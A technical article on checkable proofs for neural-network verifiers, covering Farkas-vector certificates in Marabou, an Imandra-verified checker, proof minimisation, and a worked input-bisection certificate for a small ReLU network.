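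One alternative is to make the network's arithmetic exact. If all weights and intermediate values are whole numbers within the range the machine can store, sums are the same in any order. Jia and Rinard suggest a version that restricts values to multiples of fixed steps, but note that researchers know less about training and verifying such networks. They also consider exact solvers, but these would be slow and would prove facts about an exact network that no common library can run.

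Another option is to translate the network into C and use a program verifier that models floating-point operations. Murray reports that this has worked only on small networks. The largest network in one such benchmark has 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solved few of its problems.

### What the 2026 competition penalises

In this year's verification competition, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, as Ladner and colleagues explain. Because a "holds" answer is accepted unless a rival tool refutes it, a tool that guessed "holds" would gain points on average if rivals refuted fewer than one in 16 of its guesses. One entrant, SobolBox, which came twelfth, samples the network instead of bounding it, and its developer describes its "holds" answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

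The organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026. Earlier competitions had accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. The input must now satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it on a CPU, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output violates the property exactly, any tool that answered "holds" loses points. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the "holds" answers stand.

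Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds. If the exact real-number function only barely satisfies a property, the program's output could violate it, and a verifier that correctly proved the property for the exact function would then lose 150 points.

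## Network verifiers that output checkable proofs

In the verification competition, a tool loses points for a false "holds" only if a rival finds a counterexample. With a certificate, anyone could check the answer directly. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to produce certificates, and they knew of no earlier verifier that did so.

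### Why "holds" is harder to check than "violated"

Running the network on a single input is enough to check a "violated" answer, but a "holds" answer covers infinitely many inputs.

Complexity theory suggests that no certificate format will make every "holds" answer quick to check. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and here the counterexample is that proof. If every "no" answer, meaning that the property holds, also had such a proof, NP would equal coNP. Isac and colleagues point out that whether the two classes are equal is a major open problem, and most researchers expect them to differ. If they do, some true "holds" answers have only very long proofs, although the proofs needed in practice may be shorter.

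### Farkas' lemma

With activation splitting, each leaf of the search is a system of linear inequalities, and the verifier has to show that the system has no solution. Farkas' lemma states that the inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ have no common solution exactly when there are multipliers yᵢ ≥ 0 for which the sum of the yᵢaᵢ is zero and the sum of the yᵢbᵢ is negative. The list of multipliers is called a Farkas vector.

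For example, take these three inequalities:

- 2x + y ≤ 4
- −x ≤ −1
- −y ≤ −3

The inequalities 2x + y ≤ 4, −x ≤ −1 and −y ≤ −3 have no common solution. Multiplying them by 1, 2 and 1, respectively, and adding gives 2x + y − 2x − y ≤ 4 − 2 − 3, which simplifies to the false statement 0 ≤ −1.

A checker needs only this easy half of the lemma. The harder half, which guarantees a suitable vector whenever there is no solution, matters to whoever writes the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) adds that a system in d variables never needs more than d + 1 non-zero multipliers; the example has two variables and uses three.

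Marabou stores its constraints as equations, together with a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The multipliers for the equations can be positive or negative. Multiplying and adding gives a single equation,

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ = 0.

The left side is largest when every variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and every variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound. If this largest value is negative, the equation can't hold. The checker can determine which bounds to use from the signs of the coefficients, so the Farkas vector needs only one number for each equation.

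### A proof tree for a network with two neurons

Isac and colleagues illustrate the certificate with a network that has two inputs, x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The first neuron receives b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and outputs f₁ = max(0, b₁). The second receives b₂ = −2f₁ and outputs f₂ = max(0, b₂), which is also the network's output y. The claim is that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. (In fact, y is always 0.)

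The root of the proof tree holds the query, which asks for a counterexample. It consists of the bounds on x₁, x₂ and y, the two ReLU conditions, and three equations:

- x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0
- −2f₁ − b₂ = 0
- f₂ − y = 0

Each inner node of the tree splits on one ReLU. On the active side, b ≥ 0 and f = b. On the inactive side, b ≤ 0 and f = 0. Each leaf holds a Farkas vector for the constraints that have accumulated on the way down. Here, two splits and three leaves are enough:

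| Leaf | Combined equation | Largest value of the left side |
|---|---|---|
| first neuron inactive | −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0 | −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 |
| first active, second inactive | f₂ − y = 0 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| both active | −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0 | −4 + 2 − 0 = −2 |

In the last row, the multipliers are −2, 1 and 0 for the three equations at the root, and −2 for b₁ − f₁ = 0, which the first split adds. The version here leaves out the printed example's assumption that b₁ is at most 0.5. Since x₁ − x₂ is at least 1, that assumption would make the query fail at the root without any split.

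To check the tree, a program first confirms that the root contains the right query. At each inner node, it confirms that the two branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the network and updates the bounds. At each leaf, it multiplies, adds and checks the sign of the result. It never solves a linear program or chooses where to split.

In the certificate for x(1 − x), a leaf was a single letter, because the checker could easily recompute the bound. Here the multipliers take work to find, so the certificate stores them, much as Gabai and colleagues stored a killer word for each box.

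### Bounds that the verifier learns along the way

Between splits, a verifier derives tighter bounds from the ones it already has. For instance, if b₁ = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ at least 2 and x₂ at most 1, then b₁ is at least 2 − 1 = 1. A run can contain many thousands of these steps, each building on earlier ones, so storing a separate proof for every step would take a lot of memory.

Marabou instead keeps one vector for each current bound, which shows how to derive that bound directly from the equations and from the bounds set by the query and the splits. When it derives a new bound from old ones, it combines their vectors in the same way. On the branch where both neurons are active, it goes through these steps (the fourth and fifth numbers belong to the equations b₁ − f₁ = 0 and b₂ − f₂ = 0):

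- b₁ ≥ 1, with the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- f₁ ≥ 1, with the vector (1, 0, 0, 1, 0)
- b₂ ≤ −2, with the vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0)

The last bound contradicts b₂ ≥ 0, and Marabou writes that bound's vector at the leaf. The memory needed for these vectors depends on the number of variables and equations, not on the number of steps in the run.

Some deductions use the ReLU itself, and no combination of equations can justify them. For example, if a ReLU's input b is at most 0, then its output f is 0. Marabou records such a step as a lemma, which consists of a Farkas vector for b ≤ 0 and the name of the rule that derives f = 0 from that bound. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

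A lemma can make much of the splitting unnecessary. In the small network, f₁ is never negative, so b₂ = −2f₁ is at most 0. By the lemma, f₂ is 0, which contradicts y ≥ 0.25. This proof has one lemma and one leaf, with no splits.

### The first test, on aircraft networks

In 2022, Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They checked four properties on each network, for a total of 180 queries. Marabou reported that the property holds in 113 of them.

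The certificates for these 113 queries had more than 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 each. The checker rejected 77 leaves, roughly one in 19,000. Every leaf passed in 97 queries. Most of the other 16 had only a few rejected leaves, and one had many.

A rejected leaf shows only that this vector doesn't prove the verifier's answer, which may still be correct. Isac and colleagues passed the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that is slower but more reliable numerically. For each leaf, cvc5 showed within 20 seconds that the constraints had no solution, so all of Marabou's answers were correct. The researchers suggest routinely using a fast verifier for most of the work and a precise solver for the few leaves whose proofs are rejected.

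Writing the certificates added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average. Isac and colleagues also switched off the parts of Marabou that tighten bounds in ways it couldn't yet prove, and the 5.7 per cent probably leaves out the time this added. Checking the certificates was faster than solving, but it's unclear by how much. They write that it was shorter "by a factor of 66.5%", which could mean that it took a third of the time or two-thirds.

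### Inexact multipliers can still give a valid proof

Marabou computes its multipliers in floating point, so they are often slightly off. Multiplying the equations in a system by any numbers and adding the results gives an equation that follows from the system, so inaccurate multipliers can make the new equation useless but not false.

Take the leaf where both neurons are active, and suppose that the solver returns −1.999 instead of −2 as the multiplier for b₁ − f₁ = 0. Now b₁ and f₁ don't cancel completely, and the combined equation is

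−2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.001b₁ − b₂ − 0.001f₁ = 0.

Since b₁ is at most 4 and f₁ is at least 0, the left side is at most −4 + 2 + 0.004 = −1.996. This is still negative, so the slightly wrong vector is still a correct proof. If b₁ had no upper bound, the leftover term could be arbitrarily large and the vector would prove nothing. Verifiers can usually compute finite bounds, because the input box is finite and they can pass its bounds forward through the network.

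The final calculation must be correct. The checker can read the stored multipliers as exact numbers and recompute the coefficients and the sum with fractions. It can instead use outward rounding, which takes less computation and fails only if the sum is extremely close to zero. Neumaier and Shcherbina described such safe bounds for linear programming in 2004.

The same idea works for a minimum. Suppose that a solver has minimised p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ subject to equations and bounds. Combine the equations with any multipliers to get c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ = 0. Subtracting zero changes nothing, so every solution satisfies

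p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ = (p₁ − c₁)v₁ + … + (pₙ − cₙ)vₙ.

Setting each variable with a positive coefficient to its lower bound, and each variable with a negative coefficient to its upper bound, gives a lower bound on the right side. This bound is valid for any multipliers, and good multipliers bring it close to the true minimum. A verifier that uses Gurobi could test a reported margin of 10⁻⁷ this way instead of relying on the solver's tolerance.

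Recomputing with fractions takes little time for each vector. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the constraints and the length of the fractions. But Marabou's own checker, written in C++, uses floating point, so if its sum comes out just below zero, the true sum might be zero or positive.

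### A checker proved correct in Imandra

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) removed this weakness in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so they could write the checker, prove it correct and run it in the same system. Immler had to trust an unverified translator to turn his Isabelle definitions into a program, but Desmartin and colleagues needed no separate translation step. Imandra's arithmetic on real numbers is also exact.

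Their soundness theorem states that if the checker accepts a proof tree for a query, no values of the variables satisfy the query's equations, bounds and ReLU conditions all at once. The proof follows the shape of the tree:

- At a leaf, the easy half of Farkas' lemma shows that the constraints have no solution. This half took nearly 200 lines, including auxiliary lemmas.
- At an inner node, any solution of the node's query must also be a solution on at least one of the two branches. If neither branch has a solution, then neither does the node.

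The checker accepts splits on a ReLU and splits on the value of a single variable, where one branch has v ≤ k and the other has v ≥ k.

The printed lemma about ReLU splits wrongly gives b an upper bound of 0 on the active branch, which would rule out every positive input to the neuron. The printed code correctly sets a lower bound of 0, and Imandra checked the code, so the misprint doesn't affect the theorem.

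Several things remain in the trusted code base:

- **Imandra.** It runs the checker, and it also accepted the proof that the checker is correct.
- **The translation into a query.** The theorem starts from equations and bounds, so other software has to derive these correctly from the network file and the property. In the 2022 version, Marabou also simplified the query before it began to record a proof.
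- **The rules for ReLU lemmas.** Desmartin and colleagues wrote these rules in Imandra but hadn't yet proved them sound. They switched the lemmas off for their tests, although they say that larger problems depend on them.

The translation is hard to verify because its input formats are not fully defined. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out that neither ONNX, the usual file format for networks, nor VNN-LIB, the usual format for properties, has a formal semantics. The ONNX documentation describes convolution in one sentence and gives no formula. A certificate also does not cover rounding in the deployed network, because the query describes the exact real-number function.

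Desmartin and colleagues measured the checker's speed on two sets of networks, one with 137 ReLUs for predicting collisions between vehicles and one with 32 for steering a robot. They left out certificates of 5 megabytes or more, which left 276 and 180 queries. Both checkers accepted every certificate. The average times for each query were:

| Networks | Marabou, solving | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
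|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

The Imandra checker was therefore about 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the first set and about 900 times slower on the second. The 4.56- to 4.76-fold slowdown that Desmartin and colleagues emphasise compares Imandra with the time Marabou took to solve the queries. Someone who wants a checked answer has to run both programs, which takes more than five and a half times as long as running Marabou alone.

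They attribute the difference mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow to search. Most entries in these vectors are zero, so a data structure that skips zeros could save a lot of time. Outward rounding might save more, but it would also require a proof that the rounding is correct.

### Removing lemmas that the proof doesn't need

Marabou records lemmas as it finds them, so its proofs can include lemmas they don't need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage method for deleting these.

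The first stage works backwards from a leaf. The coefficients of the combined equation show which bounds the leaf uses, and the program marks the lemmas that established those bounds. It then does the same for each marked lemma. Once the search has finished with a branch, the program can delete any unmarked lemmas there.

The sum at a leaf is often well below zero, so the second stage drops lemmas as long as the sum stays negative. In one example, the sum is −2 and relies on a lemma that lowered a variable's upper bound from 1 to 0. With the old bound, the sum would be −1, which is still negative, so the program can drop the lemma.

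As printed, the algorithm also drops a lemma when doing so raises the sum to exactly 0, which is no longer a contradiction. A program with this mistake could turn a valid certificate into an invalid one, which a correct checker would reject.

The table shows averages for the variant that Isac and colleagues call their best, which tries to drop lemmas starting with those that depend on the most other lemmas. Size is the total number of Farkas vectors for leaves and lemmas.

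| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | Checking before | Checking after | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s | +8.4% |
| CERSYVE (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s | +20.2% |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s | +10.0% |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1.4% |
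| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | +7.3% |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +8.1% |

On CORA, whose networks have 1,750 ReLUs, checking the original certificates took longer than the average solving time of 1,278 seconds. So checking a certificate can take longer than finding it, even with a fast C++ checker.

The original certificates also use a lot of memory. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which Marabou turns into about 600 equations, so a vector has about 600 entries. At eight bytes per entry, the average certificate before minimisation would take about 1.5 gigabytes. With a limit of 16 gigabytes, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and solved the other 123. When it used only the first stage, it never ran out of memory and solved 151 queries. The remaining 29 reached the five-hour time limit.

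Another possible way to shorten a certificate is to use a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits. A verifier can sometimes replace a network with a smaller one that allows every output of the original, and perhaps others. The certificate then needs one proof that the property holds for the smaller network and another that the replacement loses no outputs.

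### Certificates for bound propagation

Many leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, pass bounds through the network layer by layer. Certificates for these verifiers have to justify the straight lines that replace each ReLU. Suppose that a neuron's input b lies in [−1, 3]. Its output f = max(0, b) then satisfies

λb ≤ f ≤ 0.75(b + 1)

for any λ between 0 and 1. The upper line is easy to check. It equals f at both ends of the interval, and because the graph of f bends upwards, f can't rise above the line in between. A verifier of this kind starts at the output and replaces each neuron with one of its two lines, until only the inputs remain. Every replacement multiplies a true inequality by a non-negative number and adds it to another, so the result is the same sort of proof as a Farkas vector.

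A certificate could therefore list the input range of each neuron and the slope λ the verifier chose. After an activation split, it would also need the multipliers for the conditions b ≥ 0 or b ≤ 0. α,β-CROWN spends much of its time improving such slopes and multipliers, and a checker could use the final values without repeating that search. The checker would still have to recompute the bounds with exact arithmetic or outward rounding, because α,β-CROWN computes them in PyTorch, which can't round outward.

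*TorchLean* (2026) takes a step in this direction. It defines networks inside the proof assistant Lean and includes a proved core of interval bounds, as well as CROWN-style bounds. Its certificate checker tests the bounds that each operation receives, the inequality claimed at each step, the phases of the ReLUs and the final property. TorchLean runs and verifies a network from the same description, so there is no separate translation into a query that could introduce errors.

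Isac, Refaeli and colleagues also discuss a method that uses a solver to test the mathematical reasoning behind such a verifier. This test can show that the formula for the upper line is right, but it doesn't rule out rounding errors or programming mistakes in a particular run. A certificate could expose those errors.

Certificates are easier to produce for binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. Questions about these networks can be written using true-or-false variables, and solvers for such problems commonly output proofs already.

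### Which verifiers still give no proof

Network verifiers still rarely produce proofs. In November 2025, Isac and colleagues wrote that there had been only "a handful of attempts" to make them do so. The proof-producing version of Marabou runs reasonably well on only some competition benchmarks, and they tested all of those.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, presented by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer in 2025, is another attempt to generate verification proofs and check them separately. They consider bugs inevitable in tools with more than 20,000 lines of code.

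α,β-CROWN doesn't appear to write a certificate that a separate program could check. Marabou's format wouldn't fit it without changes, because Marabou can't yet write proofs for the straight-line bounds on which α,β-CROWN relies.

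## A certificate for input bisection, worked on a small network

Marabou's certificates record activation splits and a list of multipliers for every leaf. Verifiers for networks with few inputs often split the input box instead. A certificate for such a search can be almost as short as the string of letters for x(1 − x), because the checker can compute the bound on each box from the network.

The network, file format and checker below are illustrations and don't come from a published tool, but they combine methods that do. α,β-CROWN can search by input bisection, as the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, and *TorchLean* includes a Lean proof that its interval bounds for networks are correct.

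### Four small boxes

The network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

One of the two terms is always 0, so y equals |x₁ − x₂| and is never more than 1. The claim to prove is that y is at most 1.3.

Interval arithmetic bounds the two neurons separately. On the whole square each of them can reach 1, which gives a bound of 2, so the search has to split:

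| x₁ | x₂ | First neuron, at most | Second neuron, at most | Bound on y | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 1 | 1 | 2 | halve x₁ |
| [0, 1/2] | [0, 1] | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | halve x₂ |
| [0, 1/2] | [0, 1/2] | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | leaf |
| [0, 1/2] | [1/2, 1] | 0 | 1 | 1 | leaf |
| [1/2, 1] | [0, 1] | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 | halve x₂ |
| [1/2, 1] | [0, 1/2] | 1 | 0 | 1 | leaf |
| [1/2, 1] | [1/2, 1] | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | leaf |

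In the notation used for x(1 − x), with the number of the halved input in place of each S, the whole certificate is

12LL2LL

The same seven symbols also prove the tightest possible bound, that y is at most 1. No finite tree could prove the tightest bound for x(1 − x). It is possible here because y reaches 1 only at two corners of the square, and in the small boxes at those corners one neuron is always 0, so the interval bound is exact.

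### The checker

The checker takes the network, the starting box and the number 1.3 from the statement of the claim, and only the splits from the certificate.

```
check(box):
    s = next symbol of the certificate
    if s is L:
        return upper_bound(box) <= 13/10
    if s is the number of an input:
        cut the box in half along that input
        return check(lower half) and check(upper half)
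    return false

upper_bound(box):
    for each neuron, layer by layer:
        lo = hi = the neuron's constant
        for each incoming value in [a, b] with weight w:
            if w >= 0:  add w*a to lo and w*b to hi
            otherwise:  add w*b to lo and w*a to hi
        if the neuron applies a ReLU:
            lo = max(0, lo);  hi = max(0, hi)
    return hi of the output
```

If the certificate ends too early, the next symbol is missing and the checker returns false. The arithmetic in `upper_bound` has to be exact or round outward.

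If `check` returns true for a box, the claim holds on that whole box. For a leaf, this follows from the interval bound, as long as the bound is valid. For a split, every point lies in at least one half, and the claim holds on both. A bad certificate can therefore waste time or be rejected, but it can't make the checker accept a false claim. For example, the checker rejects `1LL` because 1.5 is more than 1.3.

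### The same claim with activation splitting

Activation splitting needs only one split, on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y is at most 1.

If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron outputs 0, but the checker needs a linear argument to show this. Call the neurons' inputs b₁ and b₂ and their outputs f₁ and f₂, as in Marabou's format. The equations are

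- x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0
- x₂ − x₁ − b₂ = 0
- f₁ + f₂ − y = 0
- b₁ − f₁ = 0, which the split adds

Adding the first two equations gives −b₁ − b₂ = 0. Since b₁ is at least 0 on this side, b₂ is at most 0, and the rule for ReLUs gives f₂ = 0. Adding the other two equations to the first gives x₁ − x₂ + f₂ − y = 0. A counterexample would have y ≥ 1.3, so the left-hand side would be at most 1 − 0 + 0 − 1.3 = −0.3, which contradicts its being 0.

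The input tree has four leaves that need no stored data, while the activation tree has two leaves that need multipliers and a ReLU rule. A change to the network makes the difference in the number of leaves much larger. Add two neurons, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and let the output be

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂).

This is 0 everywhere on the square, but interval arithmetic gives every box an upper bound equal to the sum of its width and height. To prove that the output is at most 0.1, the search has to cut the square into 512 boxes of 1/32 by 1/16. Activation splitting still needs two leaves, because all the terms cancel on each side of the line x₁ = x₂.

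The input tree is sometimes simpler in every respect. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) illustrate Marabou's format in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* with the claim that 2 ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) never lies between 4 and 5 on the unit square. Their proof tree has one lemma, one split and two leaves. Interval arithmetic bounds the output above by 2 on the whole square, so the input-splitting certificate is the single letter L.

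A search can also mix input splits with ReLU splits. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), which deals with networks that control physical systems, each open subproblem combines a part of the input region with a list of ReLUs with fixed signs. A certificate for such a search would need another symbol for ReLU splits, and multipliers at any leaf that depends on them.

### What a real format has to settle

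A 32-bit floating-point weight is a whole number times a power of two, so the checker can read it exactly. The weight that prints as 0.1 is 13,421,773/2²⁷, or about 0.1000000015, and a checker that read it as 1/10 would be checking a slightly different network. The limit in the claim, however, is written in decimal. For a claim of "at most 0.1", the checker should use 1/10, because the nearest 32-bit number is slightly larger and using it would prove a weaker claim.

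With exact weights and midpoints, a ReLU network requires division only by powers of two, so the checker can compute bounds using integers and a shared exponent. The integers grow by at least 24 bits per layer, which is manageable for seven layers of weights. Outward rounding is faster, but it adds the rounding routines to the trusted code base.

If every cut is at the midpoint, the certificate doesn't need to store the cut positions. Solovyev and Hales likewise stored only the variable to split. But midpoints can miss the best cut. For instance, if the search starts from [0, 1], no midpoint ever falls on a kink at x = 1/3.

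Storing the cut as a number k is just as safe, because every x is either at most k or at least k, even if k has been rounded or lies outside the box. The checker only has to use the same k for both pieces.

Using straight-line bounds at the leaves can remove the need to split. On the whole square, each neuron in the worked network has an input b between −1 and 1, so its output is at most (b + 1)/2. The two neurons' inputs are negatives of each other, so adding these bounds gives y ≤ 1, and the certificate shrinks to L.

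On larger networks, a proof can depend on better bounds. *TorchLean* reports a test on 30 problems with networks that recognise handwritten digits. Without splitting, interval bounds proved none of them and CROWN-style bounds proved six. An outside program that also optimised the bounding lines found bounds good enough for 13.

The checker can recompute such lines by a fixed rule, which requires more code but no storage. If the verifier has optimised the lines, the certificate must store either the slopes or multipliers for each leaf. In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, for instance, the multipliers at a leaf can prove that the safety margin is never negative.

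A certificate should include a hash of the network file, such as SHA-256, so that someone who later installs the network can tell whether it is the one that passed the check. The proof doesn't depend on the hash, because the checker reads the weights from the file it is given and proves the claim for those weights. The hash should cover the file that the deployed program loads. If a script first converts that file into another format for the checker, a matching hash doesn't rule out errors in the conversion.

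### Why few inputs matter

If the search halves each of d inputs k times, it makes 2^(kd) boxes:

| Halvings of each input | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 12 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 32 | 4,096 | 2⁷⁸⁴ |
| 2 | 16 | 1,024 | about 17 million | 2¹⁵⁶⁸ |
| 4 | 256 | about 1 million | about 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2³¹³⁶ |

With interval bounds, halving the overestimate everywhere means halving every side of every box, which multiplies the number of boxes by four for a network with two inputs and by 32 for one with five.

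*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, which they believed was the first system to use interval arithmetic to guarantee such properties of networks. They prove that repeated bisection makes its bounds as tight as necessary. But their printed formula for cutting each input into N pieces combines only the first pieces of all the inputs, then only the second pieces, and so on. With d inputs, this gives N boxes instead of Nᵈ, covering only a diagonal strip. For the worked network with N = 4, these boxes would give an upper bound of 0.5 on y, although y reaches 1. The mistake seems to be only in the formula, since ReluVal itself bisects boxes and keeps both halves.

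In practice, a search rarely has to split every input equally finely. Wang and colleagues consider a small example with output ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y), where x is in [4, 6] and y is in [1, 5]. The claim is that the output is at most 20. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 22. Halving the range of y lowers the bound to 20, which proves the claim, while halving the range of x lowers it only to 21. To choose which input to split, ReluVal multiplies the width of each input's range by a bound on how fast the output changes with that input, and picks the largest product. Here both neurons are always active, so the output is x + 2y. The products are 2 for x and 8 for y, so ReluVal splits y.

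The simplest rule for α,β-CROWN is to halve the longest side, but according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the choice of which input to split can greatly affect the bound. The checker is the same whichever rule the search uses.

Input bisection suits controllers because their inputs are often a few measurements, such as distances, angles and speeds. The number of neurons doesn't directly affect the number of boxes, although a network whose output changes quickly with its input needs smaller boxes, and so more of them.

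### Aircraft-collision networks

Isac and colleagues tested Marabou's certificates on the ACAS Xu networks, which belong to a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs score the possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so there are 300 ReLUs but only five inputs to split. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

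One property says that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. Wang and colleagues proved it for all 45 networks in 14,603 seconds, or about four hours. The older solver-based verifier Reluplex had not finished after five days. ReluVal's advantage varied widely over the 15 properties they tested:

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal |
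|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 45 | more than 443,560 s | 14,603 s |
| φ₂ | 34 | 123,420 s | 117,243 s |
| φ₄ | 42 | 13,920 s | 442 s |
| φ₇ | 1 | more than 86,400 s | 9,240 s |
| φ₁₀ | 1 | 23,683 s | 10.9 s |
| φ₁₂ | 1 | 2,556 s | 0.1 s |

Wang and colleagues don't report how many boxes these proofs needed. They give counts only for a different test, in which ReluVal searched for inputs that violate a property. In one case, where only the distance varied, they report 262,144 pieces, of which 163,915 were safe. That total is exactly 2¹⁸, so they probably counted pieces of the smallest size, even where ReluVal had settled a larger piece without splitting it. The total is therefore a poor guide to the size of a certificate.

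They do report that the trees were often lopsided, which left some processors idle while others worked on the deep branches. They also measured the effect of better bounds. ReluVal carries linear formulas in the inputs through the network until it meets a ReLU whose sign is uncertain. Compared with plain intervals, this reduced the tree's average depth by up to 49 per cent and the running time by 99.99 per cent. The two figures are consistent, because a full tree of depth 20 has about a million leaves and one of depth 10 has about a thousand.

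If ReluVal wrote out its tree, a checker that uses plain intervals would therefore probably reject many of the leaves. Someone would have to split those leaves further, perhaps until the tree was twice as deep, or write a longer checker that uses ReluVal's formulas and prove it correct.

The storage would be small in any case. With five inputs, each symbol takes three bits, so a tree with a million leaves fits into about 800 kilobytes. A single Marabou leaf for these networks takes about 4.8 kilobytes, as much as 6,400 leaves of the input tree. Checking a million leaves with plain intervals takes about 27 billion multiplications, since each network has 13,000 weights and each weight multiplies two endpoints. At a billion multiplications per second, this would take half a minute, though exact arithmetic would be much slower.

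Wang and colleagues found that rounding had made some of Reluplex's counterexamples false, so they left two networks out of the comparison on φ₂. Their own program, ReluVal, rounds its bounds outward in 32-bit arithmetic, but it multiplies matrices with OpenBLAS, a standard library that rounds inside each sum. A neuron here adds up to 50 products, and widening the finished sum by one step doesn't cover all these rounding errors. Their paper doesn't explain how ReluVal accounts for them, so a separate check of the leaves would be worthwhile.

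Neurify, ReluVal's successor from *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), keeps linear bounds where ReluVal switches to constant bounds. It was 20 times faster than ReluVal on average on ACAS Xu, and it cut the time for property φ₅ from 217 to 21 seconds. The same paper reports that ReluVal always timed out on digit networks with 784 inputs when each pixel could change by 5 or more.

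Even five inputs can be too many for branch-and-bound when the question is harder. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) deals with the probability of an unsafe output, which requires finding the boundary of the unsafe region. In its tests, a branch-and-bound method used for comparison timed out on every ACAS Xu problem.

### Checkers that could read such a tree

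*TorchLean* comes closest to a published checker of this kind, and it mentions branch-and-bound certificates whose leaves partition the input box. Its basic check recomputes each neuron's interval from the intervals before it. A stored interval may be wider than the recomputed one, but not narrower.

The certificate can also mark a ReLU as always active or always inactive, but the checker accepts this only if it follows from the neuron's interval. This rule suits input bisection. In the worked network, the checker would accept that the first neuron is inactive on the box [0, 1/2] × [1/2, 1], but not on the whole square, where activation splitting needs that claim.

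TorchLean's test on the digit networks used Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers, which Lean's kernel can't reason about, so its results are weaker than Lean theorems. The library also includes a precise model of 32-bit arithmetic with proved outward rounding, but it is slow. In an experiment on training a controller, a step that took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch took 1,212 seconds with this model. The library does not yet include the search itself, and its developers describe a Lean version of α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound as ongoing work.

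The 2025 version of the Imandra checker accepts splits on a single variable, so it could also read an input tree. However, it would need its unproved ReLU rules to tighten the bounds after each split.
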